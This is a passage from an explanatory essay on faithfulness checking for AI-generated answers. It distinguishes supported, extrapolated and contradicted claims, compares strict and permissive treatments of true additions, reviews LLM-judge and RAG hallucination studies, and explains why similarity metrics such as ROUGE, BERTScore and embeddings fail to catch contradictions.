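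Some numbers differ because they are counts of different things. In one example used by de Marneffe and colleagues, the text says that an explosion in Qana killed more than 50 civilians, and the claim says that an investigation had found "28 confirmed dead thus far". They label the pair a contradiction, which is reasonable if 28 is meant as the death toll. But investigators could have confirmed only 28 of the more than 50 deaths by then, so the claim is extrapolated under the strict definition.

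### Wider scope and greater certainty

Claims that change a source's "some" to "all", "may" to "does", or correlation to cause are usually extrapolations. In these invented examples, a different reading makes them contradictions.

| Passage | Claim | Extrapolated if | Contradicted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some participants improved" | "All participants improved" | "some" means at least some | "some" means some but not all |
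| "The researchers concluded that the drug may reduce attacks" | "The drug does reduce attacks, according to the study" | "according to the study" only names the source of the idea | the claim reports the researchers' conclusion |
| "The study found a correlation between sleep and attacks but could not establish a cause" | "The study links lack of sleep to attacks as a cause" | "links" means that the study raises the possibility | "links" means that the study established the cause |

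The labels in the second and third rows depend on whether the claim is about the world or about the study. "Lack of sleep causes attacks" is extrapolated, because it could be true even though this study could not establish it. "The study proved that lack of sleep causes attacks" is contradicted.

Under Yin and colleagues' rules, a claim is supported only if it keeps the document's scope, certainty and qualifiers, and a causal claim is supported only if the document states the causal link. These rules identify unsupported claims but do not by themselves separate extrapolations from contradictions. Every checker in their comparison did poorly on lost or altered qualifiers, with a best accuracy of barely 45%.

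Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often language models widen the conclusions of research. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and some models also summarized 100 full-length medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in the originals and the summaries:

- a statement about a whole category with no quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective"
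- a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- a recommendation, where the original might only describe a result

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the abstracts contained one, for the four newer models that the researchers tested both with a simple request and with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

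| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across the study, asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Setting their temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. The researchers tested the newer models in March 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

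For the 100 full-length articles, the odds of generalizing were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek generalized more than the expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which did not generalize significantly more than the articles. However, the experts were writing for other experts, and press officers might generalize more.

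Many of these changes would count as extrapolated under the formal definition. One original text concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at improving glycaemic control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, dropping the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period. Other changes are harder to classify. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not" significantly increase them. Under the study's criteria, the change of tense is an overgeneralization, but many annotators would accept the sentence as a fair report. The figures are therefore better evidence of a tendency toward broad wording than of the exact rate of extrapolated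 claims.

Statements without a quantifier are also hard to judge because readers interpret them differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found such mismatches among laypeople, scientists and language models. In the running example, "The drug reduces migraine attacks in adults" is extrapolated if it describes a general tendency. If it refers to all adults, the 66 participants who did not report fewer attacks are counterexamples, and the label "contradicted" is defensible.

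### Claims that mix right and wrong parts

The sentence "Of the 210 adults in the trial, 54 reported fewer attacks" is right about the 54 but wrong about the 210. If it is treated as a single claim, the source contradicts it, and *FEVEROUS* would also label it refuted. An annotator who splits the sentence would record one supported claim and one contradicted claim. Both approaches are defensible, and the choice depends on whether annotators check whole sentences or the smallest separate facts.

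Checking smaller units of text can make errors easier to find. Yin and colleagues tested their checker on three-sentence news summaries, first as wholes and then one sentence at a time, rejecting a summary if any sentence failed. Checking each sentence separately raised balanced accuracy, the average of the checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, from 64.3% to 69.0%.

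Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error. "The 54 adults improved because they took the drug" splits into "54 adults improved" and "they took the drug". The passage supports both, if reporting fewer attacks counts as improving, but it doesn't support the "because". An annotator therefore has to judge the causal link as a separate claim.

### Text with two readings

One document in VeriGray, the benchmark from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, concerns a Russian jet that Turkey shot down near its border with Syria. According to the document, Turkey insists that the jet ignored warnings "to leave its airspace", while Russia says the shooting happened in Syrian airspace. In one summary, Turkey claims that the jet ignored warnings to leave *Syrian* airspace. VeriGray records two verdicts for this sentence, contradicting and explicitly supported.

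The difference most likely comes from "its". The summary names the wrong country if the word refers to Turkey, but is right if it refers to Syria. Turkey is the more natural reading, and all the annotators of FaithBench, where the example originated, marked the summary as an unwanted hallucination. Fewer than 1% of the 2,044 sentences in VeriGray are ambiguous in this way.

The ambiguity can also be in the answer, where earlier sentences often resolve it. Yin and colleagues give an example with two phones, one with a titanium body and one with an aluminum body. "Its body is made of titanium" is supported if "its" refers to the first phone and contradicted if it refers to the second. The preceding sentence recommends the first phone, so a checker that reads that sentence can determine that the claim is supported.

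### Passages that conflict with themselves

Suppose a passage says that a clinic tested a drug in 120 adults, and later says that "all 118 participants" completed the trial. The first sentence supports the claim that there were 120 participants, and the second seems to contradict it. If two people dropped out and the writer used "participants" loosely, the passage is consistent and the claim is supported. If both numbers are meant as the total, one is wrong, and the passage doesn't show which. The formal definitions give no usable verdict in that case, and VeriGray leaves out self-contradictory documents. A checker in practical use can't leave them out, so it should report the conflict instead of choosing a number.

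de Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictory pairs of texts, mostly from news and Wikipedia, and concluded that real contradictions arise mainly because information changes over time or because people have different views of an event. An annotator should therefore check dates and speakers before labeling an apparent conflict a contradiction. In one pair, eyewitnesses said that a man named de Menezes had jumped over a subway turnstile, while leaked documents suggested that he walked in casually. The pair is labeled contradictory because the two accounts conflict, but a passage that attributed each account to its source would still be consistent. It would support the answer "Eyewitnesses said that he jumped over the turnstile", while "He jumped over the turnstile" would be an extrapolation.

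### Answers that wrongly call the passage silent

An answer may state that the migraine passage does not give the number of participants, when the passage gives it as 120. An annotator who checks only claims about the trial will find nothing to check and may treat the sentence as a refusal to answer. One who also checks claims about the passage will mark it as contradicted. The second verdict is better, because the sentence is a false claim about the source. "I can't answer that" would not be a contradiction, since it makes no claim about what the passage contains.

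The sentence "The passage does not give the percentage of participants who improved" is harder to classify. The passage does not state a percentage, but a reader can calculate 45% from the two numbers in the passage. The sentence is true if "give" means "state" and false if "give" includes anything that follows from the text.

An answer that correctly states that the passage omits something is supported, even though no sentence in the passage mentions the omission. But the omission does not justify a claim about the world. For example, the lack of an opening year for the clinic in the passage does not support "The clinic has never published its opening year". Sometimes a source itself reports that something is absent. In another of Yue and colleagues' examples, the answer is that Rockstar Games has not officially announced a release date for the video game GTA 6. The reference estimates a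 date but says that there is "no official confirmation". Yue and colleagues label the answer attributable, while GPT-4 classified it as extrapolatory.

### An order of questions for annotators

An annotator could take these questions in order:

1. Is the claim about the passage itself? If so, read the whole passage to see whether it contains what the claim says it does or doesn't.
2. What do the names and pronouns refer to? Use the question and the earlier sentences of the answer. If two readings remain plausible, judge and record both.
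3. Does the claim have separate parts? Judge each one, including any causal link between them.
4. Do the relevant sentences of the passage conflict? See whether different dates, speakers or quantities explain it. If not, flag the conflict and give no verdict.
5. Does the passage give enough to conclude that the claim is true, allowing for rounding? If so, it is supported.
6. If not, could both the passage and the claim be true in some realistic situation? Consider a second event, a fact with several values, an incomplete list and a weaker reading of "some". If such a situation exists, the claim is extrapolated. Otherwise it is contradicted.

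The word "realistic" makes the sixth question looser than a strictly logical test. The question is close to the rule Voorhees describes, in which a text and a claim contradict each other if a person would most likely conclude that they could not both be true.

These questions do not settle how unlikely a situation must be before an annotator ignores it, or how much outside knowledge an annotator may use in deciding that a claim is supported. They also do not settle how to label claims that depend on vague wording, such as whether 45% is "nearly half", or on lists that may or may not be complete. Voorhees suggests labeling every pair on which annotators disagree as unknown, the equivalent of extrapolated. In a test set of 800 pairs, that would have reduced the contradictions from 72 to 64 and the supported claims from 410 to 360. But "extrapolated" would then cover both claims that the passage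 clearly leaves open and claims that people read differently. A separate label for disputed cases would distinguish them.

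## Whether a true addition counts as an error

Suppose the clinic in the running example did open in 1988. The claim is still extrapolated, but it is a true addition. On a strict view, a checker should flag it because a grounded answer should contain only what the passage supports. On a permissive view, the checker should flag an extrapolated claim only if it is false.

### The strict view

The case for the strict view has three premises:

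1. An answer presented as coming from a passage promises that the passage supports every claim in it.
2. The passage does not support an extrapolated claim, whether or not the claim is true.
3. A claim that breaks the answer's promise is an error.

It follows that every extrapolated claim in such an answer is an error, including the true ones.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, call this promise an "implicit contract" between a document-based product and its buyer: "answer from my documents or say you cannot". They tested three commercial products on 1,000 factual questions, with one web document collected for each question. For 18 of the questions, the documents did not contain the answer, so the right response was to decline. They asked each product those 18 questions three times, for 54 tries per product.

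| Product | Answered | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 |
| Google Gemini | 53 | 33 |

Across the whole test, the products were right in 97% to 98% of the cases they answered. When the documents gave no support, they were right in 45 of 74 cases, or 61%. The drop is large, although eighteen questions is a small sample and they may have been harder than the rest.

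Do Rosario and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer. Any answer to one of the 18 questions also scored −4, even if it was true. With a penalty of 9 instead of 4, Gemini scored 0.588 and CustomGPT.ai, made by the researchers' employer, scored 0.645. Counting the true additions as correct would reverse the order, with about 0.698 for Gemini and 0.665 for CustomGPT.ai.

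Each premise is open to objection. The first is true of some answers but not all. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. They point out that people naturally draw on such knowledge when they summarize. A system may not have promised anything stricter to a reader who asks for a readable summary of a news story. It can also limit its promise by marking which sentences come from the document.

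Premise 2 follows from the definition of "extrapolated", but that definition depends on how much background knowledge a reader may use. Many readers would find it pedantic to reject the claim about a neurological disorder.

Someone who accepts premise 3 can still object to counting all errors equally. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied eight systems that answer legal questions. For one system, 36.2% of the answers about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained an unsupported claim, but only 5.3% contained a contradicted one. The researchers regard contradicted claims as more severe because they give the reader incorrect law. Their figures are only a rough guide to the difference between the two rates, because those for another system are inconsistent. They report contradicted claims at 16.6% and all unsupported claims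 at 8.3%, but their definitions count every contradicted claim as unsupported, so the second rate can't be lower than the first.

### The permissive view

The permissive argument starts from the reader:

1. A claim in an answer is an error only if it harms the reader.
2. Only claims that contradict the passage or are false harm the reader.
3. A true extrapolated claim neither contradicts the passage nor is false.

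So a true extrapolated claim is not an error.

Cao, Dong and Cheung found in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) that much of what summarization models add is consistent with world knowledge, and they argue that it can give readers useful background. They built a detector that separates true from false additions of names and other entities, based on the probability that each of two language models assigns to them. Using the detector as a reward when training a summarizer made its summaries more factual without making them copy more from the source. A reward for faithfulness alone would have discouraged the true additions too.

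Treating true additions as errors can also leave the reader worse off. For example, Masimov and colleagues' cardiology system weakened 11 claims that an outside source supported.

The first objection is that an answer can be faulty without harming anyone. A model that guesses correctly about a missing document has still failed at the task, and it may guess wrongly next time. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a system that fills gaps from memory will fabricate answers about private documents, because its memory contains nothing correct about them. They did not test this, but it is plausible. However, this objection applies more to the system's habit of guessing than to any particular true claim.

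A true claim can also do harm, contrary to premise 2. Suppose an answer about a contract adds a notice period that is standard in the industry and that both parties follow. A reader who takes it to be a term of the contract may rely on a clause that does not exist. The harm comes from a false belief about the contract, which the answer encouraged by mixing the contract's terms with outside information.

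Premise 3 is true by definition, but applying it requires knowing which additions are true. The main practical difficulty with the permissive view is that this can't be determined from the passage alone, so a permissive checker needs another source of evidence. A checker that lets every extrapolated claim through will also accept invented court cases that the passage doesn't rule out.

In law, a claim can be false because the text contains no such rule. Das and colleagues asked their systems how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement, but many systems accepted the premise and built their answers on it. A checker given only a few retrieved articles would classify such an answer as extrapolation, while one given the full regulation could establish that the requirement does not exist.

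The strict view therefore suits contracts, legislation, medical records and company policies, where the reader needs to know what a particular document contains. It also suits tests of whether a system uses its documents at all. The permissive view suits tutoring, background briefings and general questions, where the documents are only a means to a correct answer, as long as someone checks the additions against other sources. Either view can suit a summary. A summary of a witness statement should add nothing, while a summary of a science article for teenagers may benefit from an explanation the article lacks.

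### Claims that combine the passage with outside knowledge

Some additions are closer to the passage than others. A document in VeriGray, the benchmark from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and "collected his sixth in 1986". A model's summary credits Nicklaus with winning the Masters Tournament six times. The inference has two steps:

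1. Nicklaus collected six green jackets (from the document).
2. A golfer collects a green jacket by winning the Masters (from outside knowledge).

A reader who follows golf will probably miss the second step and consider the claim fully supported. Other readers will find no mention of six Masters wins in the passage. VeriGray labels the claim out-dependent and requires annotators to cite a reliable web page for the outside knowledge.

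Reported error rates depend heavily on whether these claims count as errors. About 14% of the sentences in VeriGray are contradicted or fabricated, and another 8% are out-dependent, so a strict count gives an error rate of about 22%. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences are contradicted or fabricated and 15% are out-dependent or, in a few cases, ambiguous, so its error rate could be reported as 6% or as roughly 20%.

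A possible compromise is to allow outside knowledge that explains what the passage describes, but not outside facts that add to it. An answer could then rely on the meaning of a green jacket or the fact that migraine is a neurological disorder, but it couldn't give the clinic's opening year, because that is a further fact about the clinic. This rule keeps the answer tied to the passage without requiring the passage to explain everything. Some cases remain hard, because people differ in what they consider general knowledge, and a step that is obvious to a specialist may be one that most readers can't check.

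FaithBench, a benchmark by Bao and colleagues, has a "benign" label that applies only if a reader finds the addition "acceptable or welcomed". Bao and colleagues introduced the label because users often value what a model adds through knowledge and reasoning.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* criticizes this definition as vague and subjective, which seems right. Whether an addition is welcome depends on the reader and the purpose. A football fan may enjoy an extra statistic that an editor would delete. The definition also allows a benign claim to be based on logical reasoning, but a claim that follows logically from the passage alone is supported and should not count as a hallucination. Bao and colleagues themselves report low agreement on the label and call for a better taxonomy.

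*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes the benign category more simply, as information that world knowledge supports but the article lacks. This description is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on the reader's reaction, but it doesn't distinguish the green jacket inference from an unrelated true fact.

Models rank differently on FaithBench depending on whether true additions, which are labelled benign, count as errors. If only unwanted hallucinations count, GPT-4o has the lowest rate, at 39.3% of its summaries, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fourth, at 49.2%. If questionable and benign ones count too, GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest rate, at 62.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls to joint seventh of ten, at 83.6%. The rates are high because the benchmark includes only summaries that are difficult to check.

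### How the instruction changes a judge's verdicts

Valjakka and colleagues measured what happens when a language-model judge applies one view and the human annotator applies the other. They define the two criteria for an answer a and a reference R as follows:

- **Faithfulness:** y_faith(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]
- **Factual correctness:** y_fact(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

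The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 marks the answer as a hallucination. The first formula flags an answer if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. The second flags it if at least one claim either contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable detail that is false.

For example, suppose the question is what color the sky is on a clear day, and the reference answer is "Blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination under the first formula but not the second. If the question is what the capital of France is, and the reference answer is "Paris", then "Lyon" is a hallucination under both formulas. So is "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false.

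The researchers had three small models each answer 300 questions drawn from three data sets, which gave 900 answers. One annotator judged whether the answers were factually correct, consulting outside sources where the reference did not settle a detail. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271. Their Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.808, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

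Seven language models then judged the answers under both criteria. The table compares their verdicts with the annotator's on the 300 answers written by Llama-3-8B. In each pair of figures, the first is for the faithfulness prompt and the second for the correctness prompt.

| Judge | κ | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 70 → 15 | 3 → 21 |
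| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 58 → 23 | 13 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 52 → 23 | 14 → 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 96 → 42 | 12 → 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 59 → 13 | 36 → 85 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 110 of the 166 answers that the annotator had accepted. Under the correctness prompt, it flagged only 20 of them but missed 12 more faulty answers. Every judge missed more faulty answers under the correctness prompt, probably in part because it had to decide whether added details were true when the reference neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For Llama-3-8B, which was judging its own answers here, the increase in misses outweighed the reduction in false alarms.

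Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less. It differed most from GPT-5.4 on the answers written by Mistral-7B. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator had accepted, while Claude flagged 28. Their agreement with the annotator (κ) was 0.021 and 0.693, respectively. But the prompt defined any unsupported claim as a hallucination and prohibited the use of external knowledge. Claude seems to have accepted many additions that count as hallucinations under this definition, so its higher agreement with the annotator does not show that it judges faithfulness better. GPT-5.4 may have followed the instruction more closely, but the study has no human labels for faithfulness that could confirm this.

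The correctness prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured prompt for each criterion and had GPT-5-mini judge all 900 answers with all four prompts. The criterion affected κ far more than the format did. For faithfulness, κ was 0.409 with the short prompt and 0.305 with the structured one, compared with 0.714 and 0.739 for correctness.

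Another experiment tested whether additions caused the false alarms. The researchers took the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had a language model cut each one down to its core only by deleting words. One answer said the River Yarra is in Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, while the reference was just "Melbourne". Human reviewers rejected two of the shortened versions, which left 138 pairs.

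GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the 138 original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening removed the flag from 45 answers and added one to 4 others. Additions thus account for more than half of the false alarms, but not all of them, since 28 answers were flagged in both versions. The deleted text also included hedges and remarks about being an AI, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of true factual additions.

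All of these figures come from comparisons with short reference answers, not passages. Valjakka and colleagues criticize only tests of general question answering that are meant to measure factual correctness, and they accept that faithfulness is often the proper target for summaries and retrieval-based answers. Users may want a judge to flag true additions in those settings.

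## Why similarity scores miss contradictions

A checker should catch contradictions, however it treats true additions. Checkers based on similarity scores take the least compute, but they are poor at this. They flag claims that score below a threshold, on the assumption that a claim drawn from the passage will resemble it. But a claim that contradicts the passage can resemble it just as closely, since changing one word of a sentence can be enough to contradict it.

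### How the scores work

The simplest scores count shared words. ROUGE is a family of metrics for comparing a machine-written summary with one written by a person. It counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A checker can use the passage in place of the human summary:

- ROUGE-N recall = shared n-grams / all n-grams in the passage
- ROUGE-N precision = shared n-grams / all n-grams in the claim

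These ratios describe a pair of texts, unlike the precision and recall of a checker's flags. Of the two ratios, precision is more useful here because a one-sentence claim can't cover a long passage.

In slides on the ROUGE metric, Lin (2004) compares two sentences with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-N gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, although the second reverses who killed whom. The ROUGE-L variant scores the first higher because it measures the longest sequence of words that the sentence and the reference contain in the same order, which is three words for the first sentence and two for the second.

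Word overlap also misses synonyms. In an example from slides by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), the reference sentence is "The weather is cold today". BLEU, another overlap metric, gives a higher score to a sentence calling the weather sunny than to "It is freezing today".

Their own metric, *BERTScore* (2019), compares meanings instead. A language model called BERT converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the sentence. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

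cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the results. For a passage D with tokens dᵢ and a claim s with tokens sⱼ:

- P = (1/|s|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(dᵢ, sⱼ)
- R = (1/|D|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, sⱼ)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P measures how well the passage covers the claim, R measures how well the claim covers the passage, and F1 combines them. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) accepts an answer if its F1 against a reference answer reaches a single threshold.

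A third method represents each text as a single vector, called an embedding, and takes the cosine of the two embeddings. It is fast because a system can store the passage's embedding and reuse it for every claim. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, builds a graph of the question, the passages and the sentences of the answer. Its links depend on whether the cosine of two 384-number embeddings reaches 0.4.

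### The running example

The claim "The clinic tested the drug in 210 adults with migraine" shares nine of its ten words with the passage's first sentence. The supported claim, "Fewer than half of the participants reported fewer attacks", shares only "the" with that sentence and five of its nine words with the whole passage. The table gives the ROUGE-1 precision of each of the five claims, the share of its words that appear in the passage.

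| Claim | Verdict | Shared words | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clinic tested the drug in 210 adults with migraine" | Contradicted | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |
| "The drug reduces migraine attacks in adults" | Extrapolated (overgeneralized) | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| "The clinic opened in 1988" | Extrapolated (added) | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| "Fewer than half of the participants reported fewer attacks" | Supported | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |
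| "The drug was tested on people with a neurological disorder" | Depends on the rule | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.58 would flag the supported claim and accept the three that are clearly unsupported. Even the remark about 1988 scores above the supported claim, because "the", "clinic" and "in" are all in the passage.

BERTScore should do better on the supported claim, since "participants" can match "adults", but it barely penalizes the wrong number. Suppose nine of the contradicted claim's ten tokens match with a cosine of 1, and "210" matches with a cosine of 0.8. Then P is 9.8/10, or 0.98. Even if "210" matched nothing, P would be 0.90. The actual values would differ a little, because changing the number also changes the vectors of the words around it. In a longer sentence, one wrong token would lower P even less.

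Whole-text embeddings are often insensitive to numbers too. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models put the right answer closer to the question in 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. For three-digit whole numbers, the average was 50.6%. Models built on large language models did better than smaller ones, at 56% against 51%.

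This test is harder than comparing 210 with 120, because the model has to represent that 20% is over 15%. An exact copy of the passage's sentence would always have a cosine of 1, so it would score higher than the version with 210. But a checker doesn't have the correct claim to compare with the wrong one, so it has to decide whether the wrong claim's score is low enough to flag.

### Why changing the threshold does not help

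Cosine similarity and BERTScore F1 give the same value whichever text comes first, but whether one text supports another depends on the direction. "The clinic tested the drug in 120 adults with migraine" supports "The clinic tested the drug in adults", but the shorter sentence doesn't support the longer one, because it doesn't specify the number of adults or their illness. A checker that applies one threshold to these scores labels both cases the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

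ROUGE precision can change when the claim and the passage are swapped, but it only measures the fraction of the claim's words that appear in the passage. "Children took part" has a precision of 3/3 against a passage that contradicts it with "No children took part".

The order of the scores causes a more serious problem. If sim(D, s) is the similarity of passage D and claim s, a threshold τ separates a contradicted claim c from a supported claim p only if

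sim(D, c) < τ ≤ sim(D, p)

Suppose a checker flags every claim whose similarity to the passage is below a threshold τ. If a contradicted claim is closer to the passage than a supported one, any τ that flags the contradicted claim also flags the supported one. Flagging claims above τ instead would flag direct quotations.

A more complicated rule, such as flagging only scores between 0.85 and 0.95, doesn't solve the problem either. "The clinic tried the drug in 120 adults with migraine" is supported, but its ROUGE-1 precision is 9/10, the same as for the claim about 210 adults. Any rule that uses only this score must give both claims the same verdict. Getting three verdicts from one number is harder still, because contradicted claims often stay close to the passage, while added claims may be close or far away.

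Exact ties between scores are unlikely with embeddings, so the argument there depends on how often unsupported claims score as high as supported ones, which has to be measured.

### Sinha's experiments

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how many faithful answers a similarity checker flags when it has to catch 95% of the unfaithful ones. The checker averages three scores, all of which are higher for more suspicious answers:

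- 1 minus the highest cosine between the answer and any of the source documents
- 1 minus the support probability that an entailment classifier gives the answer's least supported sentence
- the share of the answer's words that have no close match in the documents

To set the threshold, Sinha scored 595 answers known to be unfaithful and sorted them from least to most suspicious. The threshold is the 30th lowest score, about 5% of the way up the list. New unfaithful answers should then reach the threshold about 95% of the time, if they resemble the ones Sinha scored. This method, called conformal prediction, limits misses but not false alarms.

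| Data set | Source of the errors | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by several models in answers, summaries and descriptions | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Errors by GPT-3 in biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

On Natural Questions, the average suspicion score was 0.493 for the swapped answers and 0.110 for the faithful ones, and a threshold of 0.474 separated them completely. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 and 0.302. Catching 95% of the errors required lowering the threshold to 0.060, and every faithful answer also scored above that.

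Lowering the target detection rate to 80% didn't help. The checker caught 80.6% of HaluEval's unfaithful answers but also flagged 90.2% of the faithful ones, which is worse than flagging 80% of all answers at random.

Sinha then had GPT-4o-mini classify HaluEval answers as faithful or hallucinated. It flagged only 7% of the faithful answers as hallucinated (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%). Sinha concludes that the errors can be detected by reasoning but not from embeddings.

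Comparing 7% with 100% overstates the judge's advantage, because the judge caught only 67% of the errors. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag about 78% of faithful answers if they also had to catch only 67% of the errors, so the judge's advantage is still large.

HaluEval's errors are also less natural than Sinha's word "real" suggests. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), the data set's creators prompted a model to fabricate the wrong answers. A model asked for a plausible falsehood may stay closer to the source than one that makes a mistake.

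RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors arose while models were doing ordinary tasks. The checker did almost as badly on it, though that result comes from only 65 faithful answers, with a confidence interval of 77.2% to 94.5%. The reannotation by Yu and colleagues suggests that some of those answers may contain errors the original annotators missed.

The WikiBio figure is much less certain because about 92% of its 238 biographies contain errors, which leaves only about 19 faithful ones. Sinha also says that the kind of answer that scores as more suspicious reverses between WikiBio and HaluEval, but the printed averages don't show this. Unfaithful answers have the higher average in both, with a wider gap on WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) than on HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302).

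The kind of error probably explains the wider gap. Sinha read 30 examples from each data set. On WikiBio, 73% of the errors were invented biographical facts, such as awards that the source doesn't mention. On HaluEval, 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, including overgeneralized claims. Invented facts lower the similarity score because they add new material, while rewordings mostly reuse what is in the source. However, the labels in these experiments don't separate contradicted claims from extrapolated ones, so there is no rate for contradictions alone.

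Sinha's broadest claim is that all "semantic" methods, however sophisticated, fail on HaluEval. The evidence is good for embeddings. A larger embedding model from OpenAI also flagged 100% of faithful answers, and a reranker, which reads both texts together to score their relevance, flagged 99%.

A pair of entailment classifiers, which are a different kind of checker from similarity scores, clearly did better than the embeddings. The pair caught 93.2% of the errors but also flagged 57% of the correct answers, so it is still of little use. The single classifier in Sinha's main checker flagged 100% of the correct answers when used alone. Results therefore vary a lot between classifiers, and these experiments don't show that all of them must fail.

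Cosine similarity also did no better than chance in an earlier test on legal answers. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o make small changes to answers that legal professionals had verified. In one answer, the duty to preserve evidence ends when a party "no longer reasonably anticipates litigation", which GPT-4o changed to when the party files a motion to dismiss.

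The cosine checker compared each sentence of an answer with every sentence of the source, and the researchers tuned its threshold on separate data. It classified 49.7% of the test answers correctly. A checker that counted shared runs of 21 characters classified 50.9% correctly, and GPT-4o as a judge classified 76.3% correctly. The cosine checker was only one second faster per answer on the development data, at 1.2 seconds against 2.2 for GPT-4o.

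GPT-4o was instructed to write these errors, so they may not be typical of real mistakes, and they may have been unusually easy for GPT-4o to recognize. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't write them, was correct 71.5% of the time, so familiarity can't explain most of the gap.

### Errors that keep the right topic

Marín argues that embeddings can detect some kinds of error but not others, and proposes the semantic grounding index for answers that ignore the passage. For a question q, a passage c and an answer r, it is

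SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c)

where θ is the angle between two embeddings. The index is above 1 if the answer is closer to the passage than to the question. An answer that mostly restates the question and takes little from the passage should score below 1. On 10,000 HaluEval questions, the average over five embedding models was 1.180 for faithful answers and 0.910 for unfaithful ones.

Marín reports the accuracy of the index as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the checker more often gives the faithful answer the more suspicious score.

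Under the document-only rule, the running example has one supported claim and four unsupported ones, which makes four pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim. Only the neurological claim has lower ROUGE-1 precision than the supported claim, so the AUROC for ROUGE-1 precision is 1/4.

The grounding index had an average AUROC of 0.805 on HaluEval. This is much better than Sinha's results on the same data set would suggest. One reason is that the index also uses the question. Another is that AUROC takes all thresholds into account, while Sinha looked mainly at those that catch nearly every error. The index is still far from reliable. At a threshold that flags 5% of faithful answers, it caught only 38% of the unfaithful ones.

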